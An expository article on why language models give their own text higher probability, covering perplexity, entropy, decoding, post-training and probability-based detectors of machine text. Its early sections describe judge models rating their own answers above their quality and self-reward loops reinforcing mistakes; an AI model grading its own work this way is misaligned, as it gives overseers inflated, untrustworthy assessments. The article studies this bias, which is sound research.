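# How language models favour their own text, and what this does to self-critique and self-training

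## How a language model scores text, and three meanings of "preferring its own"

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next word is, and chatbots write by repeating that computation. It can also score existing text, whoever wrote it. A model usually gives its own writing a higher probability than comparable writing by people. This matters because developers now have models grade, revise and learn from their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) points out that the same model is then both the evaluator and the evaluated, which puts its neutrality in doubt.

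### From token probabilities to perplexity

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position.

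Scoring an existing text uses the same machinery without the draw. The program runs through the text and records, at each position, the probability it had assigned to the token that actually comes next. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Since the product soon becomes tiny, researchers add logarithms instead, and the sum is the log-likelihood:

log P(w₁…wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

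Take the sentence "The rain stopped at noon", with invented probabilities and one token per word.

| Token | Probability, given the words before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| rain | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| stopped | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| at | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| noon | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The product is 0.0001 and the log-likelihood is −9.21. Every further token would lower the log-likelihood, so on its own it makes long texts look worse than short ones. Dividing it by the number of tokens, five, gives an average of −1.84. Perplexity is the exponential of that average with its sign reversed, e^1.84, or about 6.3, which means that each token was on average about as hard to predict as the roll of a six-sided die.

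If we replace "noon" with "teatime", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.0004, the log-likelihood falls to −16.12 and the perplexity rises to about 25, although four of the five words are the same. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to one particular model, not whether the rain really stopped at teatime or which sentence reads better.

Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing the perplexities of two models that do this differently. It depends on the preceding context too, because a reply that looks odd on its own may be quite predictable after the question that prompted it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) therefore computes the perplexity of each reply with its prompt in front of it.

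The likelihood gap is the average log-probability per token that a model gives its own text, minus the average it gives human or reference text. If a model had written the "noon" sentence and a person the "teatime" one, the gap for that pair would be −1.84 − (−3.22), or 1.38. A real measurement averages over many texts.

### Entropy, cross-entropy, KL divergence and temperature

Unlike perplexity, which describes a single text, four more quantities describe whole distributions. Let q be the model's probabilities for the words that could appear in a given place, and p the frequencies with which people use those words there.

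Entropy is the average unpredictability of draws from a distribution when that same distribution scores them:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x)

For the four-word example it is about 1.21. Cross-entropy is the average when one distribution supplies the words and another scores them:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Suppose people used the four words equally often. The cross-entropy would be 1.59, so the human words would average a log-probability of −1.59. The model's own draws would average −1.21, which gives a likelihood gap of 0.38. But if people wrote "all" every time, the cross-entropy would drop to about 0.8 and the gap would turn negative. The definitions therefore don't guarantee that a model's own text scores higher. It usually does, but this is an empirical fact that needs an explanation.

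Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p. The documentation page *Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, from the software library dit, gives this identity and explains the divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to encode p with a code built for q. With natural logarithms, as used here, the unit is nats instead of bits, and the divergence in the example is 1.59 − 1.39 = 0.20. TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)* explains that the quantity is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions match, and changes if p and q are swapped. It is easy to confuse with the likelihood gap because both start from the cross-entropy, but KL divergence subtracts the entropy of the human distribution, while the gap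 subtracts the entropy of the model's.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy on a huge body of mostly human text. Since the entropy of that text is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's.

Temperature, written τ, is a setting that a user or developer applies when the model writes. The program divides every logit by τ before the softmax:

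q_τ = softmax(u/τ), where u is the list of logits

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" reaches 0.95. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Adjusting the temperature is useful because always taking the most probable token produces generic and repetitive text, while sampling from the unadjusted probabilities picks a strange word too often, since the many improbable tokens have a sizeable combined probability.

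Lowering the temperature when the model writes widens the likelihood gap, even though the network has not changed. In the four-word example, if the model writes at 0.5 and then scores the result at the ordinary setting of 1, its draws average −1.02 instead of −1.21.

### A higher probability, a higher rating, and recognition

People use the phrase "models prefer their own text" for at least three different findings. The first, likelihood-level self-preference, is the positive likelihood gap just described. The second, verdict-level self-preference, is a judge model's tendency, when scoring or comparing answers, to rate its own higher than their quality warrants. The third, self-recognition, is a model's measured ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues deliberately use the word "self" in a modest sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself,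 and "prefer" has a similarly modest sense here.

A verdict differs from a likelihood because of how researchers obtain it. Wataoka and colleagues place two answers in a prompt, label them A and B, and ask the judge which is better. They then read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" where the judge gives its choice, and divide the first by the sum of the two. Because judges often favour the answer in one position, they repeat the comparison with the answers swapped and average the results. The result is the probability of a letter given everything in the prompt, and it does not include the probability of the words in answer A. The judge could assign those words a low probability and still put nearly all its weight on "A". Panickssery and colleagues measure recognition in much the same format, but ask the model which of the two texts it wrote.

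A judge's high rating of its own text shows bias only when compared with some measure of the text's quality. Wataoka and colleagues use human preferences as that measure. They take the cases where people preferred the judge's own answer and calculate how often the judge agreed, then subtract its rate of agreement in cases where people preferred the other answer. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second scores 0.3. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means that the judge undervalues its own answers. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the average rank a judge gives its own answers among those of several models, over 805 instructions. However, an unbiased judge would also rank its own answers first if they were the best.

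A judge may also seem to prefer its own text only because it favours machine-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) crosses several writers with several choosers in a grid to look for any preference a model has for its own text beyond the taste that all the choosers share.

Probability, rating and recognition can each occur without the others, as two constructed examples show. A model might write a short program with a bug in it. Every line is what the model would be expected to write, so the program has a high probability and a low perplexity. But if the same model is shown the output of a failed test and asked to grade the program, it may well give a poor grade. Low perplexity also doesn't establish that the model wrote a text. A famous speech that appears thousands of times in the training data will be highly predictable to the model, even though a person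 wrote it.

Ratings can also rise for reasons other than likelihood. Suppose two human-written answers are equally predictable to a judge, and one is labelled "you wrote this". If that answer's score goes up, the label is responsible. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) examines labels of this sort. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tests for favouritism towards the names of models, with no self-written answer to score. A judge can also favour its own answers without being able to recognise them, for example if it rewards bulleted lists and also tends to write them. Panickssery and colleagues explicitly allow for this possibility in their definitions.

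Recognition without high probability or a high rating is perhaps the least familiar case. Someone might ask a model for a weather report in the voice of a drunken pirate, then later show it the report without the request. The model would now assign the wording a low probability, but it might still recognise the report as its own from a stock closing phrase. It may then mark the report down for getting the weather wrong.

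### Four loops in which a model meets its own text

In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, sometimes for several rounds. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. The model has the draft in its context when it writes the criticism, and both the draft and the criticism when it writes the revision. Success depends on the criticism finding real faults and the revision fixing them without adding new ones.

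In self-consistency, the model answers one question many times at a temperature above zero, and the user accepts the most frequent final answer without asking the model to criticise any of them. If 14 out of 20 attempts at a sum end in 42, the user accepts 42. That share estimates the total probability the model places on 42 across all the lines of reasoning that lead there, so the method relies directly on the model's probabilities.

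Other loops change the model's weights. When a model trains on its own rewards, it generates several answers, scores each one using its own outputs, and is updated to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may be the model's judgment of the answer, its confidence in the answer, or the answer's agreement with the majority. Researchers call such a reward intrinsic because it uses no outside check, such as running code or consulting an answer key. One possible effect is sharpening, in which probability shifts towards the answers the model already favoured.

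Developers can also train a model on its own text without any reward. They generate text, perhaps filter it, and train the model or its successor to predict it, much as in pretraining. The sampling temperature affects what the model learns. If it trained on its own completions of "So long and thanks for", sampled at temperature 0.5, it would learn to give "all" a probability of 0.59, up from 0.44. Another round at the same temperature would raise the probability further.

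Likelihood-level self-preference could weaken these loops in three ways. A model could rate predictable text generously, so that mistakes in it survive review or even earn a reward. In self-consistency and confidence rewards, the preference could affect the result without any such rating, because the model's own probabilities already determine which answer wins. When a model trains on its own text, common phrasings could crowd out rare ones.

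Missing knowledge could also explain why a model fails to catch its own mistakes. A model that makes a mistake because it lacks some fact will probably still lack that fact when it reviews the answer, and 20 attempts may share the error. This would happen even without a likelihood gap. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to vary one and hold the other fixed, for instance by giving a judge the same mistake twice, once in wording the judge would have produced itself and once in wording it would not.

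## Why a model's own text looks more probable to it than human text

Whether a model assigns higher probability to its own text than to human text, and by how much, depends on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities, on the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and on how much of human writing the model has learned to predict. A short derivation separates these causes.

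### A formula for the gap

As before, let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's. Text drawn from q and scored by q has an average log-probability of −H(q) per token. Human text scored by q averages −H(p, q), and since cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, this equals −H(p) − D(p‖q). Subtracting one from the other gives:

gap = H(p) + D(p‖q) − H(q)

For whole texts, each quantity is the total over the text divided by the number of tokens. If q matches p exactly, the KL divergence is zero, the entropies cancel and the gap disappears. A perfect model sampled at temperature 1 would therefore predict human text as well as its own. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) used this to test real models in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measure the same gap with the sign reversed in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language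 Models*, and call it the entropy calibration error.

Most programs don't draw words straight from q. They lower the temperature or exclude unlikely words first. If r is the distribution they actually draw from, and q still does the scoring, the gap becomes H(p, q) − H(r, q), which splits into three parts:

gap = [H(p) − H(q)] + D(p‖q) + [H(q) − H(r, q)]

H(q) − H(r, q) is the effect of decoding, the procedure that picks the words. H(p) − H(q) is positive when the model's distribution is narrower than people's. This often happens after post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. D(p‖q) measures what the model has failed to learn about human text.

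Decoding alone can make a model's text more probable to it than human text. Suppose a language has only three words, and the model has learned exactly how often people use each one.

| Word | People, and the model at temperature 1 | The model at temperature 0.5 | Log-probability at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.658 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.237 | −1.20 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.105 | −1.61 |

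In this example, the model's probabilities match human usage. Human text has an average log probability of −1.03 nats per token, a perplexity of 2.80. If the model writes at temperature 0.5 and scores the result at temperature 1, its own text averages −0.91, a perplexity of 2.49. Over 200 tokens, the gap of 0.12 per token adds up to about 24 nats, which makes a typical text by the model about 20 billion times as probable as a typical human one.

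If the model writes at temperature 1 but training has narrowed its probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gap is 0.32, of which 0.23 comes from the model's lower entropy and 0.09 from the KL divergence. With flatter probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the gap is −0.03.

When a model lacks a piece of knowledge, its own text looks more probable to it than human text if it puts most of its probability on a wrong answer. The gap is much smaller if it spreads its probability suitably over the plausible answers. Suppose a human author names a particular street, and the model can only spread its probability evenly over 100 plausible names. The human author's choice has a surprisal (negative log-probability) of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Any name the model writes there has the same surprisal, so there is no gap. If the model instead puts 90% of its probability on one wrong name and shares the rest evenly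 among the other 99, the human author's choice has a surprisal of 6.9 nats, while the model's own choices average 0.8.

### How decoding sets the sign

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, while nucleus (top-p) sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. All four methods favour likely tokens. In the three-word example, top-k sampling with k = 2 would never produce C, which would give a gap of about 0.14. Greedy decoding would produce A every time, for a gap of 0.34.

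*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) measured these effects in OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. The model continued the openings of web pages it had not seen in training, producing 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each decoding method, and then scored them. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) ran a similar comparison on Meta's newer Llama-3.2-3B, with 2,000 human texts from 11 domains and 37 decoding settings. The table gives some of the perplexities from both papers.

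| Source of the text | GPT-2 Large | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 14.32 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | – |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | – | 2.64 |
| Temperature 0.7 | – | 4.10 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 11.07 |
| Nucleus, total 0.95 | 13.13 | 19.07 |
| Temperature 1, nothing excluded | 22.73 | 38.08 |

Taking logarithms turns these perplexities into gaps in log-probability per token between the model's text and human text. For GPT-2 Large, the gap is 2.12 with beam search, 0.19 with sampling at temperature 0.9, and −0.61 with plain sampling at temperature 1. In both models the gap changes sign at a temperature between 0.9 and 1. The Llama figures are less precise than they look, because the perplexity doesn't always rise as the pool of permitted tokens grows. It falls from 16.04 at k = 50 to 9.63 at k = 75, probably because a few very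 strange texts raise some of the averages. The pattern is still clear, since the perplexity at temperature 0.5 is less than a fifth of the human figure.

### Why plain sampling makes the gap negative

The last row of the table shows plain samples scoring as less probable than human text. One might expect the two to score about the same, because pretraining pushes q towards p. Braverman and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, which had a perplexity of 23.7 on human test text and 61.2 on its own long generations. Older kinds of network showed it too.

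The cause is a difference between training and writing. During training the model predicts each token from a stretch of human text. When it writes, it predicts each token from its own earlier output, so an odd choice becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Braverman and colleagues proved how little a good training score guarantees here. If the KL divergence is at most ε per token, the vocabulary has M tokens and the text has T, the cross-entropy and the entropy of the model's own text can differ per token by as much as

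√(2ε(T + 1)) · (log M + log(1/ε)/T)

(The proof first mixes a tiny share of uniform noise into the model to avoid probabilities near zero.) Even with an ε of 0.01, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 200 tokens give a bound of about 22 nats, which is twice the largest entropy a single token can have, so it excludes no possible value.

Cao and colleagues tested whether larger models have less of this problem, using 19 pretrained models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, short stories or programs and had it continue them at temperature 1. The models' entropy was well above their loss on human text and rose as the continuation grew longer. On prose, this gap was almost as large in large models as in small ones, but on code it shrank moderately with size.

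A simplified model of language may explain the difference. In this model, some words occur only once in the training data, and producing one of these words derails the rest of the text. If the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α, then after m training examples the chance of producing a word seen only once shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and extra data barely helps, because new rare words keep appearing. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3 and extra data helps more. The measured exponents were fairly close to these predictions, though three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

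Imperfect learning therefore has two opposing effects on the gap. It adds the KL divergence to the model's average loss on human text, and it raises the entropy of the model's own text because rare tokens can derail it. The second effect is larger in these pretrained models at temperature 1.

### How post-training narrows the distribution

Chat assistants rarely run in that condition because developers usually post-train them. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, lowers the entropy of the model's text and raises its loss on human text. Both changes widen the gap between the two. In the largest tuned models, entropy ended up below the loss on human text even without a lower temperature. Tuning affected large models more than small ones in some model families but not in others.

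Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five in most of their comparisons, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A two- to fivefold reduction lowers H(q) by 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token, and if nothing else changed, the gap would grow by the same amount. However, the branching factor alone doesn't establish a positive gap, because it involves no human text. Yang and colleagues also computed it after nucleus sampling with a cumulative probability cutoff of 0.9 had removed the least likely tokens.

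More than one stage of post-training reduces the variety of a model's text. In one public series of models, training on example answers reduced the branching factor for story writing from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training on people's preferences between answers reduced it to 2.17 with either of two common algorithms, DPO and PPO. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers kept more of the variety. Among the OLMo-2 models, training on example answers caused the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter version (42.3%, against 20.5% for preference training), but preference training caused the larger drop in the 13-billion-parameter version (25.6%, against 14.9% for example answers).

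Before post-training, a model's probabilities may already be concentrated after certain openings. Yang and colleagues had a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model write responses, with a much smaller tuned model supplying one word whenever the large model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the response, and the large model's branching factor fell even though its weights had not changed. The researchers suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards such openings, for example "Sure".

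The effects of decoding and post-training also overlap, so they can't simply be added. On science and mathematics exam questions at temperature 0.6, again with nucleus sampling, the branching factor was 1.31 for the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 1.28 for its tuned version. Post-training made little difference here because decoding had already removed most of the alternatives.

### Why the most probable text is not the best text

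The methods that produce the widest gap also produce some of the worst writing. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 Large with beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university. In the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, 29% of the beam-search passages and 74% of the greedy ones ended in a loop, compared with 0.3% of human passages. Each repetition of a phrase makes another more probable, so loops sustain themselves. Plain sampling hardly ever looped, but it often produced nonsense. In machine translation, the most probable output is often an empty string, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) note in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*.

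The quality of text tends to rise with its probability up to a point and then fall. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that it falls because people avoid stating the obvious, while a text made only of predictable words would state nothing else. This may explain why highly probable text is dull, but human text would fall short of the maximum probability even if people did not avoid stating the obvious.

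*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates the reason with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but it turns up only 0.08% of the time. It is about 160 times as probable as any particular sequence with 14 heads, but there are 38,760 of those, so 14 heads is a far more common result. More than half of all attempts give 13, 14 or 15 heads. Random draws nearly always come from this large group of individually less probable sequences, called the typical set, and their log-probabilities cluster around the negative of the entropy. Because this happens even with a coin, the typical set can be explained without assuming that speakers try to be interesting.

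Meister and colleagues turn this into a prediction about text quality, which they call the expected information hypothesis. They define the information in a text y as −log q(y), and predict that the text will seem human when its information is close to the entropy of human language, which they estimate from the model. A text is hard to follow if it has too much information and boring if it has too little.

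To test the hypothesis, they generated stories and news summaries with several decoding methods and had five people rate each of 200 examples per method and task. The information content of human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated machine texts tended to contain much less information, meaning the model gave them higher probabilities. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly better ratings on average than texts outside it. This is good evidence against using probability as a measure of quality, but it comes from English text and small models of the time. It also doesn't show that matching the entropy makes a text good, since a story with the right amount of information can still contradict itself.

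Ahmed and Singh tried to apply the same principle. Their decoding method estimates how much entropy would follow each candidate token, then adjusts the token's probability so that the output's entropy matches the data's, which in effect aims for a gap of zero. It beat the usual sampling methods on mathematics problems, creative writing and summaries. The mathematics result is the most persuasive, because a language model judged the quality of the stories and summaries.

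### Prompt, length and domain

Perplexity depends on the preceding context, so the model's text and the human text should follow the same words when comparing them, as they did in the studies by Holtzman and colleagues and Cao and colleagues. An unusual prompt can also change the model's entropy. Yang and colleagues found that extra instructions, particularly lists of words to avoid, sometimes raised the branching factor.

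The gap in log-probability between a model's own text and human text grows faster with length than chance variation does. In the three-word example, the log-probability of 10-token human texts has a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, roughly the same as the gap. Over 200 tokens the gap is 24 nats and the standard deviation only about 5, which is why detectors built on the gap need enough text.

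The gap per token can also change as a text goes on, but the evidence on the direction seems to conflict. Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises as a pretrained model writes, while Yang and colleagues found that it usually falls. The most likely explanation is that the fall comes from nucleus sampling, which removes the rare tokens that derail a text. In an experiment that fits this explanation, Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a model's output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. Plain sampling keeps adding similarly surprising tokens, which nucleus sampling mostly prevents.

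How strongly a model seems to favour its own text can depend heavily on which human text it is compared with. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) grouped tokens by their rank among the model's predictions and used the counts to tell GPT-2's text from human text. Earlier work with the same method had scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but Ippolito and colleagues scored between 0.52 and 0.56. They think the drop is probably due to the human texts, which were children's books, scientific abstracts and newspaper articles in the earlier work but web pages like those GPT-2 was trained on in theirs. A model compared with human writing from an unfamiliar field may therefore seem to favour its own text when much of the difference is due to subject matter.

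## Detecting machine text by its probability

Detecting machine text by its probability is the most direct practical test of the likelihood gap. Such a detector scores a document with a language model and attributes it to a machine if the text is predictable enough. Some human text is as predictable as some machine text, so a single threshold can't fully separate them, and the methods became more elaborate as a result.

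Researchers usually report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen machine text gets a more machine-like score than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while a value near 0 means the score separates the texts well but in the wrong direction. Researchers can instead fix the false-positive rate, the share of human texts the detector wrongly flags, and report the share of machine texts it catches. This is more informative when a flag could lead to an accusation, since even a 1% rate means wrongly flagging about 100 of every 10,000 human-written essays.

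### Average probability and word ranks

The simplest detector flags a text x of n tokens when its average log-probability under the model q exceeds a threshold t:

log q(x) / n > t

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used this rule as a baseline. Five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters continued news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories at temperature 1, and each model scored its own text. The average AUROC was 0.83 on news, 0.82 on Wikipedia and 0.95 on stories, and it tended to be lower for the larger models.

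These results can be consistent with the negative gap that GPT-2 shows at temperature 1, because AUROC only counts which of two texts ranks higher. A few very improbable samples can lower the average a lot while barely changing AUROC. The choice of human text also matters. Ippolito and colleagues used human text close to GPT-2's training data and classified each 192-token passage by whether its likelihood was closer to the human average or the machine average. They were right only 61% to 65% of the time.

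An average also hides what the alternatives were. A probability of 0.05 might belong to the best guess at a point where hundreds of words would fit, or to a very odd choice where one word was nearly certain. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, therefore present a visual tool that shows each word's rank among the model's predictions, along with its probability and the entropy of those predictions:

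rank(xᵢ) = 1 + the number of tokens with a higher probability than xᵢ at position i

GLTR colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10 of a language model's predictions, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple below that. Machine text comes out mostly green and yellow. On 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources, a classifier using the ranks had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one using average probability. People used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machines did. The colours also raised 35 students' accuracy at spotting machine text from 54% to 72%.

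Much of this advantage probably came from the particular human texts used, since most of it disappeared in the comparison by Ippolito and colleagues. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, replacing probabilities with the logarithms of ranks raised the average AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.05.

Neither rule accounts for a missing prompt. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem, after they asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" and "astrophysics" are a surprising combination, so the answer's perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text.

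### Comparing a text with its alternatives

DetectGPT corrects for unusual subject matter by comparing a passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A second language model, T5, replaces two-word stretches covering about 15% of the passage, and the detector scores all the versions:

d(x) = log q(x) − average of log q(x̃) over the altered versions x̃

The versions share a topic, so the topic's effect on their probability largely cancels out. When the passage came from q, most changes lower its probability because q already favoured likely wording. Changes to a human passage may raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues call this curvature, since d approximates how sharply the log-probability bends downwards around the passage. The method raised the average AUROC to 0.97 on news and 0.92 on Wikipedia, but only from 0.95 to 0.97 on stories.

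DetectGPT needs about 100 altered versions of each passage, and works best when the scoring model also wrote the text. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested it on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using the small open model GPT-Neo to score it. With a scoring model that had not written the text, DetectGPT did worse than the simpler method it refines, plain average log-probability. Its AUROC was 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for GPT-4, compared with 0.94 and 0.82 for average log-probability.

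Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, leaves the passage unchanged and considers what other tokens could have appeared at each position. This is much cheaper because the scoring model computes the probabilities of all those tokens anyway. If r is the model that proposes the alternatives, their expected log-probability, summed over the passage, is

μ(x) = Σᵢ Σᵥ r(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) log q(v | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

and the score is

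d(x) = (log q(x) − μ(x)) / σ(x)

where σ(x) is the standard deviation of the alternatives' total log-probability. If r and q are the same model, −μ(x) is the model's total entropy over the passage. The numerator then measures how much more probable the text is than one would expect from the model's own uncertainty at each point.

Fast-DetectGPT took about 4 minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours, and it had an AUROC of 0.99 on text from five open models. Using two models other than the ones that wrote the text, it scored 0.96 on ChatGPT and 0.91 on GPT-4. On stories, it detected 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a 1% false-positive rate, but detecting 89% of GPT-4's raised that rate to nearly 10%.

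Binoculars, the detector by Hans and colleagues, uses the same two quantities but divides one by the other:

B(x) = log q(x) / μ(x)

If we reverse both signs and average over the tokens, the numerator of the Binoculars ratio is the logarithm of the perplexity, and the denominator is what Hans and colleagues call log cross-perplexity. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for" had four possible continuations with an entropy of 1.21. The log-probability of "all" is −0.82 and that of "that" is −2.53. If one model supplies both q and r, the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT is about 0.4 for "all" and −1.3 for "that", while the Binoculars ratios are 0.7 and 2.1.

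When the text may come from an unknown model, the scoring model's own entropy may not be a reliable baseline. Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, therefore takes r and q from two related models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and measures how surprising one model's choices are to the other. A person's choices should be more surprising than that. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly attributed it to a machine. Fast-DetectGPT can also use two models, so the two methods are more similar than they look.

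The table gives the share of ChatGPT texts that plain perplexity and Binoculars caught, both using Falcon models.

| Texts | Perplexity, 0.01% false positives | Binoculars, 0.01% | Perplexity, 1% | Binoculars, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 86% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| News | 65% | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Student essays | 78% | 98% | 88% | 99% |

Plain perplexity had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three datasets, so AUROC alone would not have shown how much machine text it missed at the strictest setting. Binoculars was less consistent on other models. In a test from March 2024, it missed 3% of 129 answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro but 58% of 129 answers from GPT-4.

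### How sampling settings change the result

Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT typically gives human text a score of about 0 and machine text about 3. But if a model samples words directly from its own probabilities and also serves as both q and r, its text would average 0 too, because the expected log-probability of each word is exactly minus the entropy at that point. A clearly positive score therefore requires another factor, such as a lower temperature, the exclusion of unlikely tokens, or a difference between the model that writes and the one that scores.

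Dubois and colleagues tested both detectors on their texts from Llama-3.2-3B, scoring the texts with that model and its instruction-tuned version. This should favour the detectors, since they had access to the model that generated the text. The table shows some of the AUROC values.

| Setting | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
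| Temperature 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. With an AUROC of 0.02, Binoculars still separates human and machine text almost perfectly, but it ranks the machine text as more human. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for suspiciously high scores, could fix such cases. Fast-DetectGPT often could not tell human and machine text apart. Both detectors did worst where the scoring model's entropy was high, and entropy predicted their failures much better than perplexity did. People trying to avoid detection can reduce accuracy further.

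### Results in 2026

Detection accuracy varies too much across recent tests for any single figure to be meaningful. *ARB* (2026) reports that Binoculars detected 93.5% of the text that models wrote from scratch, and Fast-DetectGPT 91.2%, at a 1% false-positive rate. But in *DetectZoo* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.96 on one set of news texts and 0.67 on another, although the human articles in both came from the XSum collection. Plain log-likelihood averaged 0.48 on the harder set, slightly worse than guessing.

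More elaborate scores don't always detect machine text better than simple ones. *DetectRL-X* (2026) tests detectors on text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, and rates them by F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed machine texts against false alarms. With thresholds set on DeepSeek-V3's text, Binoculars averaged 76, the simpler log-likelihood 67 and Fast-DetectGPT 54.

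Detection is much harder when a model rewrites a person's text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. At a 1% false-positive rate, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites. This is unsurprising, because a rewrite keeps the human author's content and scientific abstracts are already fairly predictable.

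The most puzzling result comes from *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026). On 200 texts from M4, a public collection of human and machine writing, GPT-2's perplexity averaged 30.2 for the machine texts and 40.0 for the human ones. This is the usual gap, although the ranges overlapped heavily. If both distributions were roughly bell-shaped, the machine text would be more predictable in about two out of three pairs of one machine and one human text. Yet Binoculars was right only 50.3% of the time.

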